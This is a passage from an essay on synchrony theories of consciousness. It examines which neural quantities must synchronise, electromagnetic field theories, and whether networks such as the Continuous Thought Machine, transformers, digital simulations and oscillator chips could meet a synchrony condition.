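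The remaining option is to accept that three synchronous neurons are very faintly conscious. Herzog and colleagues ask what would happen if someone connected two such groups. There might be one experience, two separate ones, or several new ones in overlapping groups.

A synchrony theorist can partly answer this by saying that the two experiences merge when the groups synchronise. But any part of a synchronous group is itself synchronous. Nine neurons firing together contain 466 groups of three or more, including the full set, and each would meet the condition. The theory therefore needs a rule for which group counts, such as a formula for the boundary of a synchronised system.

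### Small networks with distant modules

Singer and Melloni's theory requires the synchronised units to be distant and specialised, which three neighbouring neurons are not. But even a tiny network could easily meet the distance requirement. The three neurons could have long fibres and sit in different lobes of the brain, or in dishes in different cities connected by cables. Delays and intermediate connections could be added just as easily without making the network large.

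A network needs only a few more neurons to have specialised modules. In the nine-neuron network, the first group could respond to red, the second to leftward motion and the third to a high-pitched sound. If the groups oscillate and synchronise whenever the three features come from one object, the network has a small-scale version of long-range synchrony between specialised modules.

Weak connections between the groups don't necessarily prevent them from synchronising. In Kuramoto's equation, two oscillators with equal natural frequencies lock with any positive coupling unless they start exactly half a cycle apart, and weaker coupling only makes them take longer to lock. Noise would disturb real neurons, so their connections would need some minimum strength, but this doesn't require more neurons.

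A theorist can still require a module to do something more demanding than detect red, such as recognise words or faces. This would exclude the nine neurons, but consciousness would then depend less on synchrony and more on what the modules do, and none of the five theories specifies how much a module has to do. A theorist could also accept that the nine neurons are conscious, but no experiment on such a network could confirm it, because the network can't report anything.

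Richer modules also make it unclear what to count. Suppose an engineer connects an image classifier, a speech recogniser and a motion detector, each with millions of units, and gives each module one oscillator that regulates its output. When the three oscillators synchronise, the system has three synchronised units if one counts the oscillators, but millions if one counts the units inside the modules.

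## Which quantity has to synchronise

A synchrony theory has to specify which quantity must synchronise. A neuron has a membrane voltage, fires spikes at some rate and adds to the electric field around it. Any of these can be in step with its counterpart elsewhere while the others are not. Engineers have also extended the word "synchronisation" to networks whose units have no phase.

### Spikes, voltages, rates and fields

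A spike is a pulse of about a millisecond that a neuron sends down its output fibre, and an electrode beside the cell can record it. Two neurons are synchronous in this sense if their spikes coincide, within a few milliseconds, more often than expected by chance. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, averaged over perhaps a tenth of a second. Averaging removes the fine timing, so two neurons' rates can rise and fall together even when hardly any of their spikes coincide.

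The local field potential is the voltage in the fluid outside the cells. Pockett (2017), in *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process*, attributes it mainly to activity at synapses, with spikes contributing little. When a synapse on a neuron's input branch is active, positive ions flow into the branch and leave the surrounding fluid slightly negative, while an equal charge flows out nearer the cell body. The longest branches of the cortex's pyramidal cells lie parallel, so these small voltages add up if many synapses are active at once. The star-shaped cells in the middle layer have branches pointing in all directions, so their voltages mostly cancel.

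| Quantity | How experimenters record it | What synchrony means |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | Electrode beside a neuron | Spike times coincide |
| Membrane voltage | Electrode inside or attached to a neuron | Voltages rise and fall together, with or without spikes |
| Firing rate | Spikes counted over a window | Counts rise and fall together |
| Local field potential | Electrode in the tissue | Summed synaptic currents keep a stable phase relation |
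| Scalp signals | Electrodes or magnetic sensors outside the skull | The same, for much larger patches of cortex |
| Electromagnetic field | All the field and scalp sensors above sample parts of it | Contributions from many cells add up instead of cancelling |

Two areas can have coherent fields even if their individual neurons rarely fire together. Suppose the areas share a 40 Hz rhythm and each neuron fires in one cycle out of eight, chosen at random. Any given pair of neurons, one from each area, then fires in the same cycle only about 0.6 times a second (40/64). But if each area has 10,000 neurons, about 1,250 of them fire in every cycle, and the resulting synaptic currents produce a strong, regular rhythm in both areas. Spikes can also be synchronous without coherent fields, because synchronous input to star-shaped cells produces spikes but hardly any field.

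The choice of quantity can change the result of an experiment. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, cites recordings from monkeys that had learned to report a visual target with a lever. Spiking in V1 and V2 did not correlate with whether the animals perceived the target, but the local field potential between about 9 and 30 Hz did. McFadden takes this as evidence that synchronous firing tracks perception, but the experimenters measured changes in the field and the synchronous firing is inferred from them. Spiking does track perception in some areas. Pockett cites work in which each eye saw a different image and about 90% of neurons in the temporal cortex fired in line with what the animal perceived, compared with 18% in V1.

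The cat experiments found gamma rhythms in both spikes and local field potentials. Most human evidence comes from field recordings alone, but Crick and Koch's theory, for one, is about neurons firing together.

### Coherence without coupled oscillators

In 2021 Marius Schneider, Martin Vinck and colleagues in Frankfurt argued that coherent fields are weak evidence of coordinated firing. The Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* (2022) explains that they saw coherence as a result of communication between brain areas, whereas many neuroscientists had assumed that areas communicate well because their rhythms are coherent. Spikes from one area cause synaptic potentials in another, and these potentials are part of the second area's field. The first area's rhythm therefore appears in the second area's field, even if the second area has no rhythm of its own and its neurons do not fire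 in time with the input.

Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023), in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, give the formula for the simplest case, with one sender and one receiver:

squared coherence = w²α / (w²α + 1)

Here w is the strength of the connection, and α is the ratio of the sender's power to the power of the receiver's own activity at a given frequency. If w is 0.1 and α is 1, the squared coherence is about 0.01. If the sender's rhythm then grows tenfold in amplitude, α becomes 100 and the squared coherence rises to 0.5, although neither the connection nor the receiver's own activity has changed.

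Schneider and Vinck's group applied their equations to many existing recordings and collected new ones from mice and macaques, in some cases using light to control the neurons. Changes in power explained large changes in coherence, including between frontal and parietal areas. The Max Planck Society compares this to someone shouting across a street, where the sound on the far side matches the shout whether or not anyone there understands it.

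Unlike Kuramoto's oscillators, the two areas in this model can become more coherent as their frequencies move apart. Dowdall and colleagues simulated a receiver with its own 60 Hz rhythm and found that coherence rose as the sender's frequency moved away from 60 Hz. The receiver has less activity of its own at those frequencies, so the signal copied from the sender makes up more of the total. This result held for a receiver that simply accumulates its input. When the receiver resonated at 60 Hz, coherence fell as the sender's frequency moved away, which doesn't match recordings from monkeys attending to a stimulus.

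Neuroscientists haven't settled the dispute. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* describes much circumstantial but no definitive causal evidence for the older view. In the model of V1 and V2 in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, coherence and communication peak at the same frequencies because both result from the same circuit dynamics, so neither has to cause the other.

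The formula may also apply to the experiments with seen and unseen words. In Gaillard's patients, beta activity weakened for visible words while beta synchrony increased. This could happen without any coupling between oscillators if the receiving areas' own activity fell more than the sender's, since α would then rise. Melloni and colleagues found no significant difference in early gamma strength, so the formula could explain their result only if effective connections were stronger for seen words. Both experiments measured phase-locking rather than coherence, but a rhythm copied from one area to another raises either measure. Neither experiment therefore shows that neurons in different areas fired in step, which would require recording spikes in both areas.

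### Theories on which the field is conscious

For McFadden and Pockett, the field is not an indirect sign of what matters. They identify conscious experience with the brain's electromagnetic field.

McFadden starts from the binding problem. A logic gate with two inputs produces one output bit, which depends on both inputs but can't contain them both, and the inputs may have changed by the time the output appears. He calls this integration in time and argues that chains of neurons integrate information only in this way. The electromagnetic field at any point, by contrast, reflects all the surrounding charges at once. He calls this integration in space and thinks only a field can provide it.

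The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because an electric field at one point and one instant is only three numbers, too few to recover all the charges that produced it. McFadden compares the field to Wi-Fi, which a phone can pick up anywhere in range, but the phone has to decode that signal over time. If the field's whole spatial pattern carries the information instead, the information is as spread out as the neurons are.

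In a field theory, synchrony affects how strong the combined field is. If 10,000 equal sources oscillate in step, their fields add up to 10,000 times the field of one. With random phases, the total is typically only about 100 times (the square root of 10,000). McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, describes the net field of neurons firing out of step as zero, which is a fair approximation for large groups. The total is exactly zero if half the sources always trail the other half by half a cycle, so a field theory needs synchrony in the strict sense of oscillating in phase, at least among neighbouring cells that point the same way.

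McFadden argues that synchrony is essential only in field theories, since neurons pass on the same information whether or not they fire in step. One could object, following Crick and Koch, that simultaneous spikes have a larger effect. McFadden answers that unconscious processing could use such coincidences just as well. That is a reasonable objection to treating coincidence as sufficient for consciousness, but it doesn't show that conscious processing can do without coincidence.

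Pockett's version adds that the field must exceed a minimum power, which Pockett and colleagues estimate at about 50 µV²/Hz between 1 and 100 Hz. Power alone isn't enough, because dreamless sleep produces very large slow waves. The field must also have a particular shape across the layers of the cortex. Pockett considers long-distance synchrony necessary but not sufficient.

McFadden and Pockett disagree about whether the field drives voluntary action. McFadden holds that it does, by influencing neurons. McFadden estimates that one neuron's field reaches about 80 micrometres, a range that includes at most 200 neurons, and that a change of less than a millivolt can affect neurons already close to firing. Pockett replies that the field patterns fade within a few millimetres, so they cannot act directly on the neurons that start movements, and concludes that consciousness does not start movements.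 In *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness* (Hunt, Schooler and colleagues, 2024), a collection that McFadden co-edited, the editors acknowledge that some researchers regard the fields as by-products, like the whistle of a steam locomotive.

Pockett has proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the field from that of the synapses. A surgeon would inject just enough current near the auditory cortex to cancel the local field potential that a click evokes, while the synapses kept working, and then ask the patient whether they heard the click. By 2017 Pockett had not found anywhere to do it. If the patient heard nothing, that would be good evidence that the experience depends on the field, provided the current did not also change how the neurons fired.

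### Synchronisation without a phase

The Continuous Thought Machine calculates synchronisation from the activities of its units, not from fields, spikes or phases. *Continuous Thought Machines* (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that works on an input for a number of internal steps, up to 50 for an image. At each step, every unit produces a number, its activity, from the recent history of its own inputs. The program calculates the synchronisation of two units by multiplying their activities at each step, adding up the products and dividing by the square root of the number of steps. A learned factor can give recent steps more weight, but in the network trained on photographs it did so noticeably for only 3 of 8,196 pairs. The network uses these synchronisation values to produce its answers and to select which parts of the input to attend to.

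The table shows what this measure gives for a few four-step histories, without the learned factor.

| Activity of unit A | Activity of unit B | Synchronisation in the network | Phase-locking value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | None, since nothing oscillates |

Two units that never change get the highest value, and two that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart get 0. The program picks pairs at random and may pair a unit with itself. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) calls the measure a temporal correlation, but an ordinary correlation would first subtract each unit's average, which would leave only zeros for units that never change. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) more accurately calls it a second moment, meaning a sum or average of products.

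One can still find phases in this network. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* analyses the trained image classifier and finds that its state follows a moving resting point, one step behind. When the units are sorted by phase along this path, their activity forms a travelling wave. But the network's answers depend on the products, not on those phases. If a synchrony theory requires only correlated activity, the network qualifies. Crick and Koch's emphasis on correlated firing comes close to allowing that. If the theory requires spike times or a stable phase relation, the network's own measure of synchronisation is irrelevant.

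### Tokens that cluster in language models

Ordinary transformers, the networks behind most language models, may qualify on an even looser definition. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat each token as a particle on a sphere and each layer as a moment in time. Attention moves every token towards a weighted average of the others, and tokens that already point in similar directions pull harder on each other. If the sphere is reduced to a circle, each token has a single angle φ, and the equation becomes:

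dφᵢ/dt = (1/Zᵢ) Σⱼ exp(β cos(φⱼ − φᵢ)) sin(φⱼ − φᵢ)

Here β sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens, and Zᵢ makes the weights add up to 1. When β is 0, all tokens count equally, and the equation reduces to Kuramoto's with natural frequencies of 0. In simulations the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then slowly merge. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) uses "synchronization" and "clustering" as synonyms.

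The circle is a special case, and *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) points out that it has no direct practical relevance to transformers, whose tokens have many more dimensions. Clustering also occurs in higher dimensions, but the basic model leaves out the feed-forward layers that real transformers have between attention layers. Geshkovski and colleagues therefore also looked at a trained language model, ALBERT. As one paragraph from Wikipedia passed through its 24 layers, more and more pairs of tokens came to point in nearly the same direction.

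Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured the order parameter of the tokens in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. With random weights, it rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, as the theory predicts. But in the trained model it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. An order parameter of 0.81 means that the average cosine between two tokens is about 0.66, so the trained model's tokens are well aligned before attention acts on them. They may simply share a large common component, in which case their alignment would not show which tokens belong together.

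If the convergence of any state variable counts as synchronisation, ALBERT qualifies, and many other language models probably do too. Two water tanks joined by a pipe also qualify, because their levels affect each other and converge. A theorist could exclude both the language models and the tanks by requiring oscillation, since neither the tokens nor the water levels oscillate.

### A shared clock and a shared input

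Requiring a physical rhythm lets in other trivial cases. In a typical digital processor, registers (small stores for numbers) all over the chip take in new values on the tick of a clock signal. The clock signals at any two registers have a phase-locking value very close to 1. The chip therefore has a real voltage that oscillates in step across specialised modules, some of them far apart, whether it is running KomplexNet or a spreadsheet. A clock rate of 3 billion ticks a second is far above the gamma band, but an engineer could run a simple processor at 40 Hz.

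The same thing happens whenever one source drives several units. Suppose a 40 Hz input reaches two units that are not connected to each other. If they respond with time constants of 4 and 10 milliseconds, they lag behind the input by about 45° and 68°. Their phase difference is a constant 23°, so their phase-locking value is 1. If noise shifts each unit's phase independently by about 10° from cycle to cycle, the value is still 0.97. Yet switching off either unit would not affect the other.

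If two people watch the same flickering light, it can entrain rhythms in both visual systems, and an experimenter could measure strong synchrony between their brains. Nobody concludes that the two people share a single experience. Matched timing is therefore not enough, unless the theory already assumes that the units are parts of one brain.

### What the theories require besides timing

Most of the theories describe some further role for synchrony, but they rarely state it as a condition that researchers could check in another system. The table compares the five theories and the two field theories.

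| Theory | Do the units have to affect one another? | Do they have to share content? |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch, 1990 | Not directly; attention may set their rhythm from outside | Yes, they respond to one attended object |
| Llinás | Two inputs have to meet at cortical cells | No; one carries content, the other context |
| Varela | Yes, synchrony links distant regions | Not specified |
| Singer and Melloni | Not specified | Not specified; the areas have different specialities |
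| Prinz | Not specified; the representation has to become available to working memory | Yes, they carry one representation |
| McFadden | Through the shared field | No |
| Pockett | Not specified; together they have to produce the right field | Not specified |

An obvious repair is to require the units to affect one another. This excludes the two driven units and the two people watching the light. But it could exclude too much, since Crick and Koch allowed the thalamus to set the rhythm for several cortical areas, and in Llinás's theory a shared thalamic input is part of the mechanism. It also fails to exclude the processor, whose registers constantly affect one another through the circuits between them. A theorist would have to add that the synchrony must result from this interaction and not from the clock.

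Shared content is harder to define. Neurons for red and for leftward motion carry different information, but they share the object that both features belong to. McFadden does not require even a shared object, and allows a neuron for red and a neuron for middle C to contribute to the same field by firing in step.

The binding hypothesis suggests a better condition, that the pattern of synchrony must depend on what the system represents. If the red and green balls swap directions, the neurons for red must synchronise with those for rightward motion instead of leftward. A processor's clock does not meet this condition because the registers update together whatever they contain. But the products in the Continuous Thought Machine change with the input, as do the directions of the tokens in a language model. Excluding them requires a separate decision about whether activity levels and directions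 are the right kind of quantity.

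## Whether a phase stored as a number counts

Units in KomplexNet and S²-Net have phases, so a theorist can't exclude these networks for lacking them. But these phases are numbers stored in a computer's memory, whereas a neuron's phase belongs to a physical oscillation. If a theory makes consciousness depend on units reaching the same phase at the same time, does a machine meet that condition if it only calculates what the phases would be?

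### One update inside a processor

The two oscillators in the earlier worked example, A and B, start at phases of 0 and 1.571 radians (0° and 90°), with couplings of 1 and a step size of 0.25. In the equation they move towards each other at the same moment, but a simple processor gets the same result one operation at a time.

1. The processor copies both numbers from memory.
2. It subtracts A from B, which gives 1.571, and calculates the sine, which is 1.
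3. It multiplies the sine by 0.25, adds the result to A's phase and writes the new value, 0.25, in a spare place in memory.
4. It subtracts B from the old value of A, which gives −1.571, and calculates the sine, which is −1.
5. It multiplies by 0.25, adds the result to B's phase and writes the new value, 1.321.
6. The program now treats the two new numbers as the current phases, 14.3° and 75.7°.

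Without the spare place in memory, the processor would overwrite A's phase in step 3 and calculate B's move from the new value, so B would move 13.9° instead of 14.3°. The two moves are simultaneous in the model only because the program keeps the old phases until it has calculated both moves.

Other events are simultaneous in the hardware. When the processor writes A's new phase, the 32 bits that store this single value change together. But the processor updates A's and B's phases one after the other, whether they are equal or opposite, so the timing of the updates carries no information about the phases. Two units are synchronous only in the sense that memory holds the same number for both.

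A graphics processor updates many units at a time, which brings it closer to the model. But it usually groups them by position in memory, so it may update two units at opposite phases together and two at the same phase at different times.

### Three readings

On the computational reading, a stored phase is enough if it has the same role in the program as a neuron's phase has in the brain. The best argument for this is that synchrony's original role in the theory was as a label. Crick and Koch wrote that the oscillations encode no additional information, except by joining existing information into a coherent percept. Stored phases can also join information in this way, as they do for the two digits in KomplexNet.

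Grouping features doesn't require a phase. A program could label the features of one digit with a 1 and those of the other with a 2, and give less weight to inputs with different labels. The grouping would be the same, but the theory would no longer involve synchrony. A theorist could reply that it also matters how the labels arise, with many units gradually adjusting to one another. But then the theory depends on how the units interact, not just on what the phase is used for.

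The causal reading requires the machine to have parts that correspond to the oscillators and affect one another as coupled oscillators do. This has the advantage of excluding a person who works through the example above with a pencil and a table of sines. The person would write down the right phases, but the marks on the paper would not act on one another.

It is harder to say whether the numbers in a computer affect one another. One test is to change A and see whether B changes. If an experimenter changes A's phase from 0° to 45° before the update, B ends up at 79.9° instead of 75.7°, so by this test A does affect B. In the transistors, the effect passes through an arithmetic circuit that all the units share, but neurons also affect one another through intermediaries such as the thalamus. A theory that requires the right causal structure therefore has to specify how direct the influence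 must be.

The physical reading requires something in the machine to rise and fall at the phase in question. This reading is supported by the fact that synchrony has a physical effect in the brain, where spikes that arrive together affect the receiving cell more than spikes that arrive apart. Suppose each spike raises the cell's voltage by 1 unit, the increase fades with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and the cell fires at 1.5 units. Two spikes that arrive together add up to 2, and the cell fires. If they arrive half a cycle apart at 40 Hz, the first has faded to 0.29 by the time the second arrives, so the total is only 1.29 and the cell does not fire.

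A neuron's membrane gives signals at the same phase a larger effect without anything measuring the phases. In GASPnet, such signals have a larger effect only because the program multiplies them by a larger number. But a theorist still has to explain why this difference matters for experience, because matching signals have a larger effect on the receiver in both cases, and Crick and Koch were interested in that effect. A physical oscillation also can't be the only condition, because a processor's clock supplies one whatever program is running.

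### What the theorists wrote

Crick and Koch complained about the "pernicious influence" of the digital computer on psychology. Computers rely on precise coded pulses, and Crick and Koch saw no convincing evidence that the brain does. They also found it plausible that consciousness "in some sense requires neuronal activity". Taken literally, that claim excludes every electronic machine, whatever its phases. But they were arguing that researchers should study neurons as well as psychologists' diagrams of mental processes. They did not discuss whether an electronic part could replace a neuron.

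Closer to Truth describes Singer and Melloni's theory as based on interaction rather than content or location, which fits the causal reading best. But the theory places consciousness in a "dynamical configuration", which could also mean the abstract pattern that an equation describes, and a program can reproduce that pattern.

Singer and Effenberger (2025) compare brains with artificial systems in more detail in *Oscillations in Natural Neuronal Networks*, listing four features that distinguish the cortex from most artificial networks. The cortex has many recurrent connections, which let activity return to where it came from. It also uses timing to compute, stores and processes information in the same place, and computes mainly with continuous quantities.

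Singer and Effenberger then simulated networks whose units behave like a weight bouncing on a spring and gradually coming to rest. Each unit represents a small circuit in the cortex. The networks received images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time and had to identify the digit. To test what the oscillation contributed, they increased the damping until the units no longer oscillated. Oscillating networks learned faster, classified digits more accurately and were more robust to noise than non-oscillating ones with the same number of trainable parameters. When all the units had the same natural frequency, the untrained network was largely synchronous, and its overall synchrony fell as it learned.

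Singer and Effenberger attribute this performance to analogue computation by coupled oscillators, even though the oscillators were simulated, so they seem to accept that a simulation can carry out this computation. They also write that problems such as feature binding are notoriously difficult for digital computers, and they expect that engineers will be able to build analogue versions that use very little energy. Both remarks concern what a network can compute and how efficiently. The paper explicitly leaves aside how brains produce experience, so it doesn't support the idea that simulated oscillators would be enough for consciousness.

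In an earlier comparison of natural and artificial cognitive systems, Singer was more doubtful about simulation, because a digital computer has to update a simulated network in sequence and can only approximate many of the brain's analogue processes. Singer called it utterly premature to discuss whether artificial systems can acquire consciousness. Singer also suggested that some aspects of human consciousness depend on culture, and that a machine would have to grow up among people, or develop a culture with other machines, to acquire them. If so, a machine could have the right kind of phase and still lack those aspects.

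The field theories of McFadden and Pockett give the clearest answer, which is that a stored phase isn't enough, because a program that calculates an electromagnetic field doesn't produce it. A processor has fields of its own, but they follow the switching of its transistors, not the phases in its memory. The synchrony theories leave all three readings open.

### Storms and calculators

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that simulating the brain's algorithms would not produce consciousness. In the familiar version of the argument, a simulated hurricane does not make the computer wet inside. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) reply in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that a simulated calculator really does add the numbers when someone enters 2 + 2 and it displays 4. Digital currency is likewise real currency, although a simulated tikka masala is not a real one.

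A simulation keeps the abstract relations within a system and discards its material. A simulated hurricane therefore lacks the water and kinetic energy that are essential to a hurricane, but simulated addition is still addition, because addition depends only on those relations. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the hurricane argument doesn't show whether a simulated brain would be conscious, because it assumes that consciousness, like a hurricane, depends on more than abstract relations.

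They cite a similar 2025 argument by Anil Seth, one of their co-authors. Seth has challenged computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and explored more biological alternatives. So someone can agree that the hurricane argument is inconclusive and still doubt that a program could be conscious.

Synchrony is an awkward case because some of its properties survive simulation and others don't.

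| Property of synchronised neurons | In a digital program that stores phases |
|---|---|
| Phases show which features belong together | Yes |
| Matching signals have a larger effect | Yes, if the program has a rule for this |
| A change in one unit's phase affects other units | Yes, by way of the processor |
| The synchronised events happen at the same time | No |
| The units' electric fields add up | No |

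Searle's argument therefore counts against a theory that needs either of the last two properties, such as McFadden's, but not against a theory that needs only the first.

The material might also matter in a way that excludes all electronics. Chandaria and colleagues describe the philosopher Ned Block's "meat hypothesis", according to which consciousness may depend on the mechanism that carries out a function as well as on the function. In brains the mechanism is electrochemical, with neurons releasing chemicals that act on other cells. Block's evidence comes from comb jellies, which have an almost entirely electrical nervous system in at least one stage of life. They are not strong candidates for consciousness, and all the animals that are have electrochemical nervous systems. This is weak evidence, because comb jellies differ from mammals in many other ways, including the complexity of their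 nervous systems.

Waves of ions in the fluid around neurons help to drive brain rhythms, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that these large-scale patterns may be important to the unity of consciousness. If they are necessary, an electronic oscillator has the wrong kind of oscillation, so replacing a program with an analogue chip would not meet the requirement.

### The same equation in a circuit

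Engineers can build coupled oscillators that synchronise without a program to update them. In *Autonomous Learning of Attractors for Neuromorphic Computing with Wien Bridge Oscillator Networks*, Acker, Desai and colleagues (2025) ran one small network in three ways. They solved Kuramoto's equation in Python, simulated an electronic circuit in detail, and built the circuit on a breadboard, a board for testing electronics.

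The circuit contains four oscillators, each an amplifier with feedback that makes its output voltage rise and fall in a smooth wave. Resistors connect the oscillators, and each connection pulls two phases together or pushes them apart, depending on which amplifier input the resistor leads to. An outside signal sets the phases of two oscillators, and the phases of the other two settle in response.

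The network stores two patterns, one in which the phases of the four oscillators are 0°, 180°, 0° and 180°, and one in which they are 0°, 0°, 180° and 180°. In both patterns, the first and fourth oscillators have opposite phases, as do the second and third. The formula that Acker and colleagues used to set the connections therefore gives only two links, which both push phases apart. When they switched the input from one pattern to the other, the output voltages shifted and locked into the new pattern. The three versions followed similar paths, apart from deviations that Acker and colleagues attribute to imprecise components and to voltages that reached the supply limit.

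On the breadboard, nothing has to store A's old value while calculating B's. A resistor connects the two output oscillators, so each one's voltage responds continuously to the other's. The frequency is about 1/(2πRC), where R is a resistance and C a capacitance in the oscillator. With 10,000 ohms and 0.4 microfarads, it would be about 40 Hz, so a few cheap components could produce a real oscillation in the gamma band.

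In the table, "passes" means only that the kind of phase doesn't rule the network out.

| Requirement | Equation in Python | Circuit simulation | Breadboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right part in the computation | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The causal structure of coupled oscillators | Depends on how direct the influence must be | Depends on how direct the influence must be | Passes |
| A physical oscillation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
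| An electrochemical mechanism | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The circuit simulation is more detailed than the Python version and includes the voltages, but those voltages are also numbers. If a theory requires a physical oscillation, adding detail to a simulation will never satisfy it.

*An FPGA-ASIC Co-Design Framework for Capacity-Constrained Physics-Based Ising Chips* (2026) describes a larger network than four oscillators on a breadboard. Its chip has 45 oscillators, with an adjustable connection between every pair (990 in all), and uses 24 milliwatts. Each oscillator is a ring of inverters, small circuits that turn a high voltage into a low one and a low voltage into a high one, so the signal keeps flipping as it travels round the ring. An oscillator can lock to an outside signal if their frequencies are close, which *Multi-Phase Coupled CMOS Ring Oscillator based Potts Machine* (2025)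 calls injection locking. *DROID* (2025) explains that coupling brings the falling edges of two rings' voltages closer together.

The 45-oscillator chip solves optimisation problems in which each item takes one of two values. In machines of this kind, a ring in phase with a reference ring stands for +1, and a ring at the opposite phase stands for −1. A run, including programming the connections and reading the result, takes about 77.5 microseconds, so more than 300 runs would fit into one 25-millisecond gamma cycle.

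A ring oscillator is made of the same kind of transistors as a digital processor, and in both, voltages switch between high and low. In the ring, the phase is the time at which the voltage switches, whereas the processor encodes the phase as a pattern of high and low voltages, and when they switch doesn't matter. This is probably the clearest physical difference, and a theory that accepts only the oscillator chip could appeal to it.

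Magnetic oscillators have been synchronised in much larger numbers. *Ultra-large mutually synchronized networks of 10 nm spin Hall nano-oscillators* (2025) reports synchrony in arrays of up to 105,000. Each oscillator is a constriction 10 nanometres wide in a thin film, where an electric current makes the magnetisation rotate and emit microwaves. According to TechSpot's *Researchers synchronize 105,000 tiny magnetic oscillators in 45 nanoseconds* (2026), a grid of this size synchronises in 45 nanoseconds without an external clock. *Robust mutual synchronization in long spin Hall nano-oscillator chains* (2023) describes smaller chains of these oscillators running at 10 billion cycles a second. If the large grid runs at a similar frequency, it synchronises in about 450 cycles.

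In the smaller chains, 21 synchronised oscillators produced about 400 times the peak power of one, close to the 441 times (21²) that theory predicts. A program lacks this physical effect of synchrony, since storing 21 equal phases in memory would not produce a stronger microwave signal. But when a whole array shares one phase, the phases don't sort anything into groups. KomplexNet's phases do separate two digits, but they are only stored as numbers. The binding hypothesis describes neurons whose synchrony both has physical effects and sorts things into groups, and it doesn't specify which matters more.

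A single trained model may soon exist in both forms, simulated and physical. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) describes Un-0, an image generator that uses Kuramoto's equation to simulate a large population of oscillators. Training sets their natural frequencies and couplings. The company plans to build such systems directly in CMOS, the standard technology for computer chips, but had not yet built one when it released the model in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model*. If it succeeds, a chip and a simulation with the same couplings could generate nearly the same images.

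A theorist who accepts the chip and rejects the simulation has to say what the difference is. The obvious answers are that the chip's parts act on one another directly, that they change at the same time, and that each phase is the phase of an oscillating voltage. But a system can have the first two properties without the third. An engineer could give each oscillator its own small digital processor and wire the processors together. The processors would affect one another directly and change together, but each phase would still be stored as a number.

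An engineer can also add real oscillations to a digital network without changing how it works. Acker and colleagues generated their input signal with a module that stores a phase as a running number and puts out the matching voltage. Attaching such a module to each of S²-Net's 116 units would produce 116 real voltages that rise and fall at the stored phases. If nothing used those voltages, the network would give the same answers as before. A theorist could still say these voltages count, but then consciousness might depend on an output that does nothing. Or the theorist could require that the physical oscillations themselves bring the units into step, as they do on the breadboard.

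## How the open questions change the verdict on particular networks

If theorists agreed on a frequency, a duration, a distance, a quantity and the status of stored phases, they could say whether a given network meets the synchrony condition. They still could not say whether the network is conscious, because that depends on how synchrony relates to consciousness. Synchrony could be necessary for consciousness, sufficient for it, or only a sign of it in brains, as a pulse is a sign of life in people even though a pump can have a pulse and a living tree has none.

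### Necessary, sufficient or only a sign

A theory needs synchrony to be necessary before it can support a "no" about a machine, and sufficient before it can support a "yes".

| If synchrony is | A machine with synchrony is | A machine without synchrony is |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary only | Undecided | Not conscious |
| Sufficient only | Conscious | Undecided |
| Both | Conscious | Not conscious |
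| A sign in brains | Undecided | Undecided |

Singer has mostly claimed that synchrony is necessary for consciousness. In the theory he developed with Melloni, conscious perception occurs only when distant brain areas synchronise. *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (Engel, Fries and colleagues, 1999), a reply to critics that Singer co-wrote, says only that synchrony "may be one of the necessary conditions" for awareness. A later, bolder suggestion is that the sense of presence may be just what it feels like for large neural systems to synchronise. If that were literally true, synchrony of that kind would also be sufficient.

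Prinz claims that synchrony is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, at least in brains, where he identifies gamma synchrony with the availability to working memory that makes a representation conscious. Llinás's claim that consciousness arises when two inputs coincide reads like a sufficient condition. Varela proposed a plausible mechanism without saying whether it was necessary or sufficient. Crick and Koch had given up both claims by 2003, when they listed synchronised firing as one candidate for what makes activity conscious, alongside a sustained high rate, bursts, and firing in special types of neuron.

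The evidence from temporal lobe seizures and anaesthesia counts against synchrony being sufficient for consciousness, and *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2008) adds the stiffening phase of convulsive seizures. Engel and colleagues accept that the brain can probably bind features without consciousness. This seems to happen in people with blindsight, who respond to things they say they can't see. If synchrony binds features in those cases, it isn't enough for awareness.

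The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle objected that synchrony might be only a sign of awareness. Some other mechanism could be creating awareness, or synchrony could be a remote precondition for it, like the brain's supply of glucose and oxygen. Engel and colleagues conceded that their own experiment, on cats that saw a different image with each eye, couldn't rule out these possibilities. Doing so would require abolishing synchrony without disturbing anything else that matters. The closest evidence they could cite was work on insects, in which a drug blocked synchrony but left average firing rates unchanged, and the animals became worse at telling stimuli apart. That suggests synchrony can help animals distinguish stimuli, but not that awareness depends on it.

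Necessity is therefore the claim with the best chance of being true, and by itself it can only ever produce a "no".

### Does binding need synchrony at all?

The main argument that synchrony is necessary for awareness depends on binding. Engel and colleagues argue that synchrony binds signals and thereby selects them, and that awareness requires selection. If the brain binds features in some other way, this argument fails, although the measured correlations between synchrony and seeing would remain.

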